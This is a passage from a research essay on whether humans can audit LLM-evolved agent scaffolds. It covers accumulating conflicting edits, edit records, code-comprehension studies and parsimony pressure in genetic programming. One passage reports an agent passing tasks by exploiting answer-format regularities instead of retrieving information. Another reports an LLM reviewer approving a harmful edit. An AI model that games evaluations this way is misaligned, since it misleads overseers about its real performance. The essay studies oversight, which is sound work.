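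### Edits that pass one at a time

In the *HarnessX* failure described earlier, a scaffold got worse even though every edit had passed the gate. The edits were reminders for a customer-service agent that had to follow a telecom company's rules, and the search added one in each of rounds 2 to 6. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%.

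The cause was conflict between the reminders. As an invented example, suppose one reminder is to ask every customer to restart the phone before changing a setting, another is never to ask customers to repeat a step, and a third is to keep a case open until the customer has restarted the phone at the agent's request. Each makes sense alone, but the agent can't follow all three if a customer restarted the phone before calling.

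The gate in *HarnessX* was bad at detecting gradual damage, because it counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in either of two attempts. Suppose an agent starts with a 95% chance of success on each attempt, and every new reminder lowers that chance by ten percentage points:

| Reminders added | Chance of success per attempt | Chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
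| 0 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 85% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 55% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 45% | 69.8% |

All five reminders are equally harmful, but the first lowers the measured score by only 2 points and the last by 10, so a reviewer might wrongly blame the last one.

In the real run, compliance had already dropped by more than five points over two rounds when an LLM reviewed the sixth proposed edit. It noted that the five edits accepted so far were all of the same type, but approved the sixth anyway because most of the predictions made for earlier edits had come true and the system had recorded no regressions. The setup treated changes of up to 5% in one round as noise, which may have hidden the decline. By round 9, the search had replaced the accumulated reminders with a structural change, and compliance was back at 99.1%. So evolution can also clean up a scaffold, though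 here it did so only after a large drop in the score.

The damage lasted longer on GAIA. One scaffold's success rate fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% at the end of the 15-round run, despite the same gate. The questions needed different and sometimes conflicting behaviour, so a change that helped with some could make the agent less reliable on others.

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, express the general problem as a bound. If each later edit may raise the error rate on an old set of tasks by at most some amount ε, the total increase after k edits is at most

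*ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ*

If each edit may lose up to 3 percentage points, five edits could together lose 15 points without any of them exceeding the limit. Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this in practice, because a test with few attempts can't distinguish a small loss from chance.

Checking that the parts fit together doesn't solve the problem either. *HarnessX* verifies that each piece of processing code accepts and returns the right kind of data, so the search can replace one piece without crashing the others. But this check wouldn't catch two reminders that contradict each other, because both are valid text. Wei and colleagues make the same point about scaffolds built from plugins, where changing one part can affect how the others behave even if their interfaces are compatible.

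A reader could compare each new edit with all the earlier ones, but 20 edits make 190 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more edits. Reading the whole current scaffold is usually more practical, though the reader then loses much of the advantage of small, separate edits.

Another remedy, from *HarnessX*, is to keep several versions of the scaffold and send each task to the version that has done best on similar ones. If an edit helps some tasks and harms others, the system makes a new version instead of changing the existing one. On GAIA this raised the final success rate from 49.5% to 87.4%. An auditor would then have to read several scaffolds and the rule that chooses between them. Each version might be easier to understand than one scaffold full of exceptions, but the experiment didn't test that.

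Systems with several agents raise a related difficulty. In Qiu and colleagues' proposed design, each agent has its own scaffold and its own LLM editor, which is allowed to read and change only that scaffold. This keeps each editing task small and respects access limits, but no editor has access to the whole system, so a human auditor may be the first to examine how the scaffolds work together.

### What a record of each edit can show

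People can still read a scaffold in a way they can't read a model's weights. Wei and colleagues add that people can also compare versions and track changes, whereas finding out why two versions of a model behave differently may take further experiments. Qiu and colleagues likewise say that people can directly inspect and audit changes to scaffolds. Both groups are right that people have access to the text, but people may not be able to understand it in the time they have.

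*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "inspectable" in a weaker sense, to mean that code leaves structured traces of its computation that the scaffold itself can read and act on. A ten-thousand-line program can easily meet that definition even if people find it hard to read. The paper lists improvement without regressions and human oversight of safety-critical actions among the open problems.

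The records in *HarnessX* are unusually detailed. One edit in a GAIA run dealt with Wikipedia pages that came back empty. Its record cites the failed attempts, gives the cause (the browser tool couldn't load the site), and describes a new tool that gets the text through Wikipedia's API. It also includes a test in which the new tool retrieved 10,529 characters. Finally, it lists seven tasks that should improve and gives a sign that the edit had taken effect, which was at least one call to the new tool.

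With a record like this, an auditor can find out when a piece of code was added, what problem prompted it and how to undo it, which is often impossible with old human-written software. The auditor can also check the prediction. Here, five of the seven tasks did improve, and overall success rose from 74.8% to 79.6%.

But the agent had passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting regularities in the format of accepted answers instead of looking up the information. The system discovered this when it analysed the detailed logs in the next round. The record had listed no tasks at risk, and most of its predictions had come true, but they covered only which tasks would pass, not how the agent would get the answers. The search later restricted the tool to cases where the agent could confirm its output in a second way.

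Predictions of harm are much less reliable than predictions of improvement. Over nine rounds of *Agentic Harness Engineering*, about a third of the fixes that the editing agent predicted happened, and these made up about half of all fixes. Both figures are roughly five times what random guessing would achieve. Of the agent's 43 warnings that a task might break, 5 came true. A reviewer who checked only those warnings would have missed 40 of the 45 regressions. The agent used GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and newer models may do better.

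The stated reason for an edit can also be wrong or incomplete. After the first round, an edit that added 68 lines to the prompt came with a list of 14 tasks it was expected to fix, but it also fixed a database-recovery task that wasn't on the list. An edit can have unlisted effects that are unwanted, too, so the auditor still has to find out what it does, even when the stated reason shows what the LLM was trying to do.

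Undoing an edit gets harder once other edits build on it. Four of the eight edits that *Agentic Harness Engineering* describes in detail changed the same file of shell code. Later edits extended the original block on deletions, so removing that block would take away the code they depend on. A rollback point restores the whole scaffold to its state before the edit, but this also discards every improvement made since.

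The volume of logs is also a problem. One round on GAIA in *HarnessX* produces about 10 million tokens of logs, which an LLM condenses to about 10,000. No person will read the full logs of 15 rounds, so an auditor has to sample them or rely on the summaries, which can easily leave out a strange step that matters.

A scaffold can grow without producing longer logs. On a set of software bugs, the evolved scaffold in *Agentic Harness Engineering* used 12% fewer tokens per task than the much smaller one it started from. In *HarnessX*, evolution cut tokens per task by about 25% on GAIA and raised them by about 60% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. An auditor who mainly reads logs could therefore have an easier job after evolution, even if the code has grown.

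### The missing test on people

Neither *Agentic Harness Engineering* nor *HarnessX* timed human auditors or counted the faults they found. *HarnessX* can require human approval for risky edits, but its experiments didn't use that option. *Agentic Harness Engineering* says it did not test workflows that involve people, and that cleaning up a scaffold over long runs remains unfinished work.

If a scaffold becomes harder to understand, an LLM that edits it should get worse at predicting what its edits will do, so the accuracy of those predictions offers some indirect evidence. In one run on household tasks in *HarnessX*, the share of predicted improvements that came true fell from 80% in round 3 to zero in round 7. *HarnessX* attributes this to the search running out of useful changes to the prompt, which is at least as plausible as the scaffold becoming harder to understand. In *Agentic Harness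 Engineering*, the accuracy of predicted fixes swung between almost zero and almost perfect from round to round, so a gradual trend would be hard to see. An LLM may also struggle with different things than a person does, since it can read thousands of lines in seconds.

The direct test proposed at the start, with faults planted in an early and a late program, would need a different comparison here. In a run that began with one shell tool, auditors would almost certainly find faults more easily in the first scaffold than in the last, because the first contains so little code in which to hide them. It would be more useful to compare an evolved scaffold with a human-written one that performs about as well. A reasonably close match is possible, since Codex, which people designed, scored 71.9% on the tasks where the evolved scaffold scored 77.0%. The planted faults could include a way around the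 block on deletions. Researchers could also give some auditors the edit records and others only the code, to see how much the records help.

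## Are larger or more complex programs harder for people to audit?

Larger and more complex programs usually take longer to read, so an auditor with a fixed amount of time is likely to miss more in them. But among programs of similar length, the usual measures of size and complexity poorly predict how well people understand the code, and some of the code that people misread most often is very short.

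### Can a metric predict understanding?

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested whether 121 measurements could predict how well people understand code. Most described the code itself, such as its length, nesting and cyclomatic complexity, while others described its documentation or the reader's experience. Most of the 63 participants were computer science students, and 13 were professional developers. Each tried to understand up to eight Java methods (functions that belong to a class), and could look up other parts of the program or search the web. Participants who said they understood a method then answered three questions, with the code hidden, about the meaning of a name and the purpose of two calls to other code.

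None of the measurements correlated strongly with how well people understood the code. Scalabrino and colleagues dropped measurements that largely duplicated others, which left 73. They compared these with measures of understanding using a correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated, 1 when they match and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The strongest correlation was 0.16 in size, and 51 of the 73 measurements never reached 0.1. Statistical models that combined several measurements did better, but their predictions of a person's score were still off by about one question out of three.

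The methods in this experiment had only about 30 to 70 lines each, because the researchers left out any that seemed too trivial or too complex. A range that narrow can hide the effect of size, so the result doesn't show that size is harmless, and it can't be used to compare a 60-line program with a 6,000-line one.

In about a fifth of the 444 evaluations in Scalabrino and colleagues' study, a participant claimed to understand a method but got fewer than two of the three questions right. That is nearly three in ten of the cases in which someone claimed to understand. This is worrying for audits because an auditor who wrongly believes they have understood a piece of code will move on instead of spending longer on it, as they could if they knew it was unclear. The researchers later showed the most deceptive method to five experienced developers. Three said they understood it, but when one of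 them tried to describe exactly what it did, he realised he couldn't explain why it contained a loop.

### Complexity costs time

Cognitive complexity, a newer measure from the company SonarSource, adds a penalty for nesting. Two "if" statements in a row score 2, while one inside the other scores 3. Cyclomatic complexity is 3 in both cases.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, combined the data from ten earlier studies, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code:

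| What the studies measured | Pieces of code | Correlation with cognitive complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time taken | 327 | 0.54 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was | 203 | −0.29 |
| Share of correct answers | 269 | −0.13 |

People took longer over complex code but made only slightly more mistakes. The correlation between complexity and correctness ranged from −0.52 in one study to 0.57 in another. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people compensate for difficult code by spending more time on it. If so, they would make more mistakes when a deadline prevents them from taking that time, and most audits have a deadline.

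The correlation with time is much stronger here than in the study by Scalabrino and colleagues, even though this analysis included their data. One reason is that Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results of everyone who had read the same piece of code, which removes most of the differences between readers. Scalabrino and colleagues compared individual evaluations, and found that understanding depended slightly more on the reader than on the method being read. The two groups also used different correlation scales, and 0.16 on Scalabrino and colleagues' scale corresponds to roughly 0.25 in the table. The averages are more useful for judging whether programs get harder for people in general.

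How much complexity matters also depends on what the reader has to do. In one of the studies that Muñoz Barón and colleagues review, students in a first Java course had to work out the output of some programs and explain the purpose of others in plain English, two things an auditor also needs to do. Cyclomatic complexity was related to how well they traced the output, but not to how well they explained the purpose.

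### Sixteen programs in a brain scanner

In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues gave 19 students up to 60 seconds to work out what each of 16 Java programs would print, while a scanner measured changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They concluded that longer code requires more attention, and that a larger vocabulary of names and operators puts more load on working memory. The number of branches predicted mental load better than cyclomatic complexity did.

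Heavier data flow, meaning that each step depends on more earlier assignments, was also associated with higher mental demands. Such data flow makes Brameier's register programs awkward to follow, but few standard metrics include it, and cyclomatic complexity does not measure it.

Peitek and colleagues also published the share of students who got each program right. Across the 16 programs, the correlation between that share and the number of lines works out to about −0.6, compared with only about −0.1 for cyclomatic complexity. Length may have mattered so much because of the time limit, or because most of the longer programs contained loops, which may be hard for other reasons.

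Even so, programs of the same length varied widely in difficulty. Six of the programs had exactly 17 lines, and their success rates ranged from 47% to 100%. The hardest of the six, which averaged a list of numbers, had a cyclomatic complexity of 3, while the easiest, a hurricane check, had a complexity of 7. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* likewise reports that both cyclomatic complexity and SonarSource's measure deviate considerably from programmers' perceptions of code complexity.

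### What happens to larger code reviews

Code review is closer to an audit than these laboratory tasks, because reviewers look for problems in real changes. *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (2018) analysed 8,329 reviews from one company's 201-member project. Reviews of larger changes took longer but drew fewer messages. Larger changes contain more code to comment on, so they should draw more messages if reviewers were equally thorough at every size. However, the study didn't check how many faults reviewers missed, and some large changes are mostly routine.

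*The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites more direct evidence from Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), who found that reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones.

Many guidelines recommend reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, but some of the figures quoted for this limit don't support it. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching text, cites an analysis of 212,687 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in which 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. This doesn't show what share of the defects in those changes reviewers found. If 70% of all the code arrived in changes of that size, about 70% of the detected defects would be there even if reviewers were equally good at finding defects in changes of every size.

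These studies concern the size of a change, but someone auditing an evolved program may have to read all of its code. A reviewer on an ordinary project already knows much of the surrounding code. An auditor of the tenth version of an evolved scaffold may never have seen the first nine, so even a ten-line change could require reading thousands of other lines.

### Short code that people misread

Here are two pieces of Java that do exactly the same thing:

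```
boolean ok = ++a > 0 || ++b > 0;
```

```
a = a + 1;
boolean ok = true;
if (a <= 0) {
    b = b + 1;
    ok = b > 0;
}
```

Suppose a and b both start at 5. In Java, "++a" adds 1 to a before using it, so a becomes 6. The symbol "||" means "or", and Java skips the right-hand side when the left-hand side is true. So b stays at 5, though a reader who forgets this rule will think it becomes 6. The longer version has 31 tokens and the short one has 13, but in the longer version a reader can easily see that b changes only if a is zero or less.

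Researchers call small patterns like this atoms of confusion. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) asked 73 people to predict the output of tiny C programs with and without a suspected pattern. The programs averaged four lines, and 15 of the 19 suspected patterns led to significantly more errors than equivalent code without them, according to *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020). In a further experiment with larger programs, 43 people also made more errors when the patterns were present.

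Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment with 132 students, mostly in their first year, and 14 patterns. Their results for six of the patterns show why a length count can mislead:

| Pattern | Wrong answers with the pattern | Wrong answers without it | Shorter version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "and" or "or" used in place of an "if" | 22 of 27 | 8 of 28 | with the pattern |
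| Converting a number in a way that silently drops its decimals | 13 of 23 | 1 of 19 | with the pattern |
| Using a variable and increasing it in the same step | 17 of 31 | 3 of 35 | with the pattern |
| Leaving out the braces that mark where a block ends | 13 of 32 | 4 of 31 | with the pattern |
| A line with no effect | 2 of 27 | 0 of 29 | without the pattern |
| A variable where a plain number would do | 0 of 30 | 0 of 27 | without the pattern |

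In the first four rows, the shorter code caused many more errors. The last two rows contain the kind of unnecessary code that bloat produces, and it caused almost no errors. More than half of the participants found the version with the useless line more confusing, but it rarely led them to a wrong answer. The effects of these two patterns were also not statistically significant in the original C experiment.

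One useless line in a four-line program is very different from thousands, which would at least take time to read or remove. Shorter code isn't always worse. Java treats the number 013 as 11 because a leading zero means base eight, and 16 of 20 students got this wrong. But 10 of 22 got the longer, explicit version wrong, and more people called that version confusing than the short one.

Suppose an evolutionary search deducts a little from a program's score for each token. The two snippets above behave identically, so the search would keep the one-line version. Early on, this penalty mostly removes inert code, which helps the reader. Once the inert code is gone, a program can get shorter by using a simpler method or by writing the same method more compactly. The penalty rewards both equally, although only the simpler method is likely to make the code easier to audit. An LLM that writes mutations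 can easily produce compact idioms if the search rewards them, because its training data contains plenty of them.

Expressions with the same node count can also differ in clarity. For example, 2 − 4/2 and 2 − (4/2) form the same tree, so they have the same size in GP. But in the eye-tracking experiment in *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, clarifying the order of operations cut the time people spent on that part of the code by 38.6%.

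*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found these patterns about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite working code.

A wrong prediction is an imperfect sign of confusion, though. When Gopstein and colleagues asked 14 programmers to think aloud, some predicted the right output without understanding the code, and others made mistakes unrelated to the pattern. Counting correct answers can therefore make code look clearer than it is, or lead researchers to attribute a mistake to the wrong part of it.

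### A score based on people's answers

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to replace the node count with a score based on what people find hard. They surveyed 334 people about mathematical formulas like those GP evolves. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Some questions gave values for the variables and asked for the closest output. Others asked how the formula behaves, for example whether it always has a defined value.

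The researchers grouped formulas with the same structural features and multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence. They then fitted this equation, in which a higher score means that a formula is easier to interpret:

*score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings*

Non-arithmetic operations include sine and square root. A nesting is one of these applied directly to the result of another. Compare the target from the opening section with a shorter formula:

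| Formula | Nodes | Operations | Non-arithmetic operations | Nestings | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x·x + x + 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |
| sin(cos(x)) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |

By node count, sin(cos(x)) is simpler than x·x + x + 1, with less than half as many nodes, but its fitted score is ten points lower. Adding another term with plain arithmetic lowers the score by only 0.9 points, so x·x + x + 1 could grow to about 29 nodes before its score fell as low.

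Virgolin and colleagues then ran GP on 13 datasets, 50 times each. One version selected for low error and a high fitted score, and the other for low error and few nodes. On nine of the datasets, the most accurate formulas evolved with the fitted score had lower error on new data than the most accurate ones evolved with the node count. They were often slightly longer, but typically used fewer non-arithmetic operations and nested them less. So if the fitted score measures readability accurately, the shortest formulas weren't a good compromise between accuracy and readability.

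That is a large assumption. The equation explained only about half of the variation between groups of formulas and is based on just 73 groups. The researchers themselves judged how readable the evolved formulas were and didn't survey other people. The score also doesn't account for what the variables mean, so distance divided by time would score the same as distance divided by an unrelated quantity.

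An equation like this also can't be applied to a scaffold, because it counts sines, which scaffolds don't have. But researchers could apply the same method by asking people about pieces of real scaffolds, seeing which features go with mistakes, and using those features in the search. The search would then probably find code that scores well without being clear, as agents did in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* when they got feedback on complexity, so people would have to keep testing the results.

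### What a size count leaves out

When Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed the five developers, all five mentioned the quality of names as a factor in understanding code, and four mentioned comments. In the least understandable of the four methods they read, two developers thought that names such as "areTablesIdentifiers" could mislead a reader, and all five complained that there were no comments. Four gave up after about five minutes. Replacing every name in a program with a single letter would not change the number of nodes, tokens or lines, and would reduce the number of characters.

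Comments also create a problem when they stop matching the code:

```
# give up after 3 failures
if failures > 5: stop()
```

If a comment about when an agent stops is outdated, an auditor who trusts it will misunderstand the agent's behavior. LLM-driven searches could easily produce outdated comments because they change constants so often. These comments may also mislead the LLM that writes the next version. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested a related case and found that AI coding tools introduced defects into new code from faulty code that had been turned into comments so it wouldn't run. A length penalty that counts comments would remove some misleading ones, but it would be just as likely to remove helpful ones.

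A one-character error in a constant can be serious and hard to spot. For example, a cooling rate of 0.99992 appears in one of Pelleriti and colleagues' runs. A program that uses such a rate multiplies a "temperature" by it at every step and tries fewer risky changes as the temperature falls. After 10,000 steps, a rate of 0.99992 leaves about 45% of the starting temperature, whereas 0.9992 leaves about 0.03%. The two programs have the same structure and look almost identical, but the one using 0.9992 would stop exploring far too early. An auditor can't tell which value is right without knowing how long the program runs and why that rate was chosen.

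Most comprehension experiments use short, self-contained pieces of code, so they can't measure how hard it is to understand interactions between distant parts of a program. For scaffolds, this is probably their biggest omission. The conflicting reminders in *HarnessX* were each easy to read on their own. Peitek and colleagues deliberately removed all context from their programs and limited them to one screen of at most 30 lines. The evidence is therefore weakest for programs whose distant parts interact, where an auditor is most likely to need help.

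### When a model writes the code or explains it

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code written by people with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts and more high-risk security vulnerabilities. An auditor who spent the most time on the most complex code could easily overlook some of these vulnerabilities.

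People may also have to review more code at once. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a practitioner reports that the average pull request grew from 232 to 817 lines with AI. This is one informal account, and its claim that larger reviews are less thorough is an inference from older research. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on a much wider range of practitioners, but opinions don't measure how many faults reviewers miss, and there is still little controlled evidence on this. Even *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026), which tests whether models and people find the same code hard, uses the 444 evaluations that Scalabrino and colleagues collected years earlier as its human data.

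A model could help auditors by explaining the code, including details that metrics miss, such as the reason for a constant or a dependency in another file. But if the explanation is wrong, the auditor could end up confident and mistaken, which already happens often when people read code unaided.

How often models miss a bug seems to depend heavily on the kind of bug. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a leap-year mistake, in every run. Its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function interpolated between rates by the wrong method. In all five runs, Claude ignored the method, raised a concern about whether the data was sorted, and declared the implementation correct.

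Five runs of one model can all miss the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an auditor reading those five reviews might reasonably assume. The sorting concern would make the auditor more likely to trust the review, because it makes the review look careful. In a further experiment, detection rates for four models from different companies ranged from 0% to 100%, so adding other models didn't reliably solve the problem. None of these experiments involved human reviewers, so we can't tell from them whether people would have noticed the mistake or accepted the verdict.

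In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers, some of which criticized the papers' code. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code at all, and one said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it. In two cases, a scientist checked the AI's criticism by asking another AI tool. Another scientist thought the AI was right that a check was missing, but hadn't read all of the code and couldn't rule out that the check was somewhere else.

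## Does penalising size keep evolved programs small?

A penalty on size keeps evolved programs small if it is strong enough to prevent bloat, but too strong a penalty makes the search settle on tiny programs that don't solve the task. Forms of this penalty, known as parsimony pressure, differ mainly in how much fitness a program must gain to justify an extra node.

### A fixed charge per node

The simplest form, which goes back at least to Koza's 1992 book, subtracts a charge for length:

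*adjusted fitness = fitness − c × length*

The search chooses parents by their adjusted fitness but still uses the original fitness to recognise a solution. The table below applies three values of c to programs from the opening section's example and to a bloated copy of the target. Fitness is set at 10 minus the total error.

| Program | Nodes | Fitness | Adjusted, c = 0.01 | Adjusted, c = 0.5 | Adjusted, c = 1.5 |
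| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x·x + x + 1 | 7 | 10 | 9.93 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| the same with 100 inert nodes | 107 | 10 | 8.93 | −43.5 | −150.5 |
| x·x + 1 | 5 | 6 | 5.95 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| x + 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.97 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At c = 0.5, the target is still the best program and scores far better than the bloated copy. At c = 1.5, the best program is the constant 2, which ignores x. Crossover often produces one-node programs, so the search would soon find something like it. Soule described this collapse in 1998. When the coefficient is too large, fitness has almost no effect on the search, and GP converges on very small, useless programs. The collapse is also hard to reverse because a population of tiny trees tends to stay tiny.

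In this example, the collapse happens once c exceeds 4/3. The threshold depends on the size of the error and the number of nodes the target needs, so a value of c that works on one task can cause collapse on another.

A weak size penalty fails because bloated programs can have advantages that outweigh it. In the earlier example of protection, 90 inert nodes raised the share of a program's children that still worked from 20% to 92%. At c = 0.01, the penalty for those nodes would give a program with a fitness of 10 about 9% fewer children under fitness-proportional selection. It would still have more than four times as many working children as the short version.

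A constant c also has different effects at different stages of a run. Kubalík points out in the lecture slides *Genetic Programming & Bloat* that raising fitness from 0.90 to 0.91 can be a much bigger achievement than raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. At c = 0.001, the earlier gain offsets the penalty on 200 extra nodes, but the later one offsets the penalty on only 10. One variant penalises only nodes above a chosen limit, which leaves small programs unpenalised but adds another parameter to tune.

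Another approach adds the number of bits needed to write down the program to the number needed to list its errors. This gives a principled way to weigh size against accuracy, though the weighting depends on how one chooses to encode programs and errors.

### Working out the charge from the population

Poli and McPhee found a way to calculate c afresh in every generation. They started from Price's equation. Under standard crossover its operator term averages zero, so the expected mean length stays the same if length has no covariance with adjusted fitness:

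*Cov(L, f − cL) = 0*

The covariance of length with itself is its variance, so the left side equals Cov(L, f) − c × Var(L). Solving for c gives

*c = Cov(L, f) / Var(L)*

This value is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from length. The penalty removes whatever advantage length gives on average, and selection then acts on the remaining differences in fitness.

For the three programs used earlier to illustrate Price's equation, the covariance is 3.33 and the variance is (100 + 0 + 100)/3 = 66.7, so c is 0.05.

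| Length | Fitness | Charge | Adjusted fitness | Expected share of the next generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1/2 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/4 |

With the size penalty, the expected mean length is (10 × 1.5 + 20 × 3 + 30 × 1.5)/6 = 20, whereas without it the mean would rise to 21.1. The longest program can now expect only as many offspring as the shortest, although its fitness before the penalty is higher.

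Poli and McPhee report that the method keeps average program size close to the target, even when the target changes during a run. They tested it in runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer, with targets that stayed at 150 nodes, rose by one node per generation, or swung between 100 and 200 nodes.

Holding the mean constant can also stop the search from improving. Suppose the three programs had fitnesses of 2, 3 and 4, so that longer programs were better. Then c would be 0.1, all three adjusted fitnesses would be 1, and selection could not favour the better programs. With fitnesses of 4, 3 and 2, c would be −0.1. The search would then reward length, and the population would stay at a mean of 20 when it could have shrunk. The formula can hold programs at a given size, but someone has to decide what size the task needs.

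The penalty also has to be higher if the operator tends to lengthen programs, as LLM-driven mutation often does. Suppose each offspring is a copy of one of the original three programs with two lines added. To keep the mean at 20 lines, selection has to bring it down to 18 before the edits. Price's equation then gives c = 0.0875, and the adjusted fitnesses are 1.125, 2.25 and 0.375. The longest program's share of the offspring falls to a tenth, compared with a third without a penalty. An operator that adds a lot of code therefore forces the search to give up good programs to keep the size steady.

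Two assumptions make the method harder to apply to LLM-driven searches. It assumes that the number of offspring is proportional to adjusted fitness, which isn't true of tournament selection or of a search that always keeps the best program. It also assumes that the population is large enough to estimate the covariance reliably. Evolution of Heuristics keeps only four programs, so one unusual program could change the sign of c.

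### Rules that compare sizes directly

Lexicographic parsimony pressure does not require setting how much fitness to trade for a smaller program. When two programs are compared, the fitter one wins regardless of size, and the smaller one wins if their fitness is equal. A program that differs from its parent only by 100 added inert nodes therefore loses to that parent whenever the two are compared.

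Kubalík notes that this rule works well only if many programs have identical fitness. It suits the 6-multiplexer, where the score is a whole number from 0 to 64. On a curve-fitting task, two programs might have errors of 0.5312 and 0.5313, and the rule would prefer the first even if it were a thousand nodes longer.

One remedy is to sort programs into buckets by fitness and treat those in the same bucket as tied, so that the smaller one wins. The buckets can be equal in size, or they can shrink towards the top. For example, the worst half of a population of 1,000 could form one bucket, the worst half of the remaining 500 the next, and so on. With shrinking buckets, size decides many contests between poor programs but few between good ones. However, the experimenter has to set the number or proportion of buckets in advance, and so is still choosing, indirectly, how much fitness to trade for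 smaller size.

Breaking ties by size can also block improvements that need several steps. Suppose a program would score higher with a new helper function and a call to it. If a mutation adds only the helper, the score stays the same but the program gets longer, so it loses to its parent before another mutation can add the call. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) proposes a crossover that joins programs together to reduce the harm this kind of rule can do. An LLM can avoid the problem in simple cases by writing the helper and the call in the same edit.

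Sean Luke and Liviu Panait proposed double tournament, which favours smaller programs even when fitness scores differ. Programs first meet in pairs, and the smaller one wins with a set probability, such as 70%. The winners then compete on fitness. The search only checks which program is smaller and which is fitter, so the units of fitness don't matter. But a program just one node longer than its opponent still loses the size contest 70% of the time, even if it is far more accurate. If the smaller program always won, the longest program in the population could never become a parent, however good it was.

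Two-objective selection, also called Pareto selection, keeps every program that no other program beats. One program beats another if it is at least as good in both size and fitness and better in one of them. Among the five programs in the first table, this removes only the bloated copy of the target. The target stays because it is the most accurate. The other three, x·x + 1, x + 1 and the constant 2, are wrong but also stay because anything more accurate is longer.

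Such a range lets someone choose between accuracy and simplicity at the end of the search, as Virgolin and colleagues did with their formulas. But keeping that range during the search can fill the population with tiny programs, because they are easy to produce and hard to beat on size. *LLM-Meta-SR* adapts two-objective selection to programs written by LLMs.

Poli's Tarpeian method removes some long programs without running them. In each generation, it gives a fitness of zero to a random share of the programs that are longer than average. This can save considerable running time because these programs are long.

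In the three-program example, only the program of length 30 is longer than average. If the method eliminates it, selection among the other two gives a mean length of 16.7. Otherwise the mean is 21.1. Eliminating it a quarter of the time gives an expected mean of 20, the same as with Poli and McPhee's length penalty. But the method eliminates programs before measuring their fitness, so it can discard the best program found so far. Its threshold is also the population's average length, which rises if programs get longer overall.

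### Evidence from comparisons and proofs

Luke and Panait published the best-known comparison of these methods in 2006, and Kubalík's slides draw on it. They tested nine methods, each combined with the usual limit on tree depth, on four standard problems: guiding an artificial ant along a trail of food, the 11-bit multiplexer, checking whether the number of ones among five bits is even, and fitting a curve. Combining a penalty with a depth limit generally controlled bloat better than using either alone. The best method varied with the problem, which fits the weaknesses above, since ties are common on the multiplexer and rare in curve fitting.

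The comparison also shows why it is hard to judge from size alone whether a penalty has worked. A search that collapses to one-node programs has the smallest programs possible, so one also has to check that fitness hasn't fallen.

Doerr and colleagues prove the earlier bound of T + n log n on MAJORITY for one very simple search that uses the lexicographic rule as bloat control. The search keeps one program and changes it at random by inserting, deleting or replacing a leaf. It accepts the changed program if the score is higher, or if the score is the same and the program is not longer.

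A program for MAJORITY is a collection of positive and negative copies of each variable. A variable earns a point if it has at least one positive copy and at least as many positive copies as negative ones. Suppose a variable has three negative copies and no positive ones. Without bloat control, the search accepts adding another negative copy as readily as deleting one, because neither changes the score, so the surplus of negative copies can rise and fall for a long time. With bloat control, the search rejects the addition but accepts the deletion, so the surplus shrinks until adding one positive copy is enough to earn the point.

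The T part of the bound comes from clearing unwanted leaves out of the starting program, which takes time proportional to that program's size, T. The n log n part is the time needed to collect all n variables by random draws, which slows down near the end because most draws produce a variable the program already has. The same bound holds on ORDER, the other test function.

Under a lexicographic rule, which compares programs by score and uses size only to break ties, a program can grow only when its score rises. This prevents bloat in the strict sense of growth without improvement. But the rule doesn't limit how much the program can grow for each improvement. If an LLM adds 500 lines and the program passes one more test, the search keeps all 500, even if five would have been enough.

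### A token budget for scaffolds

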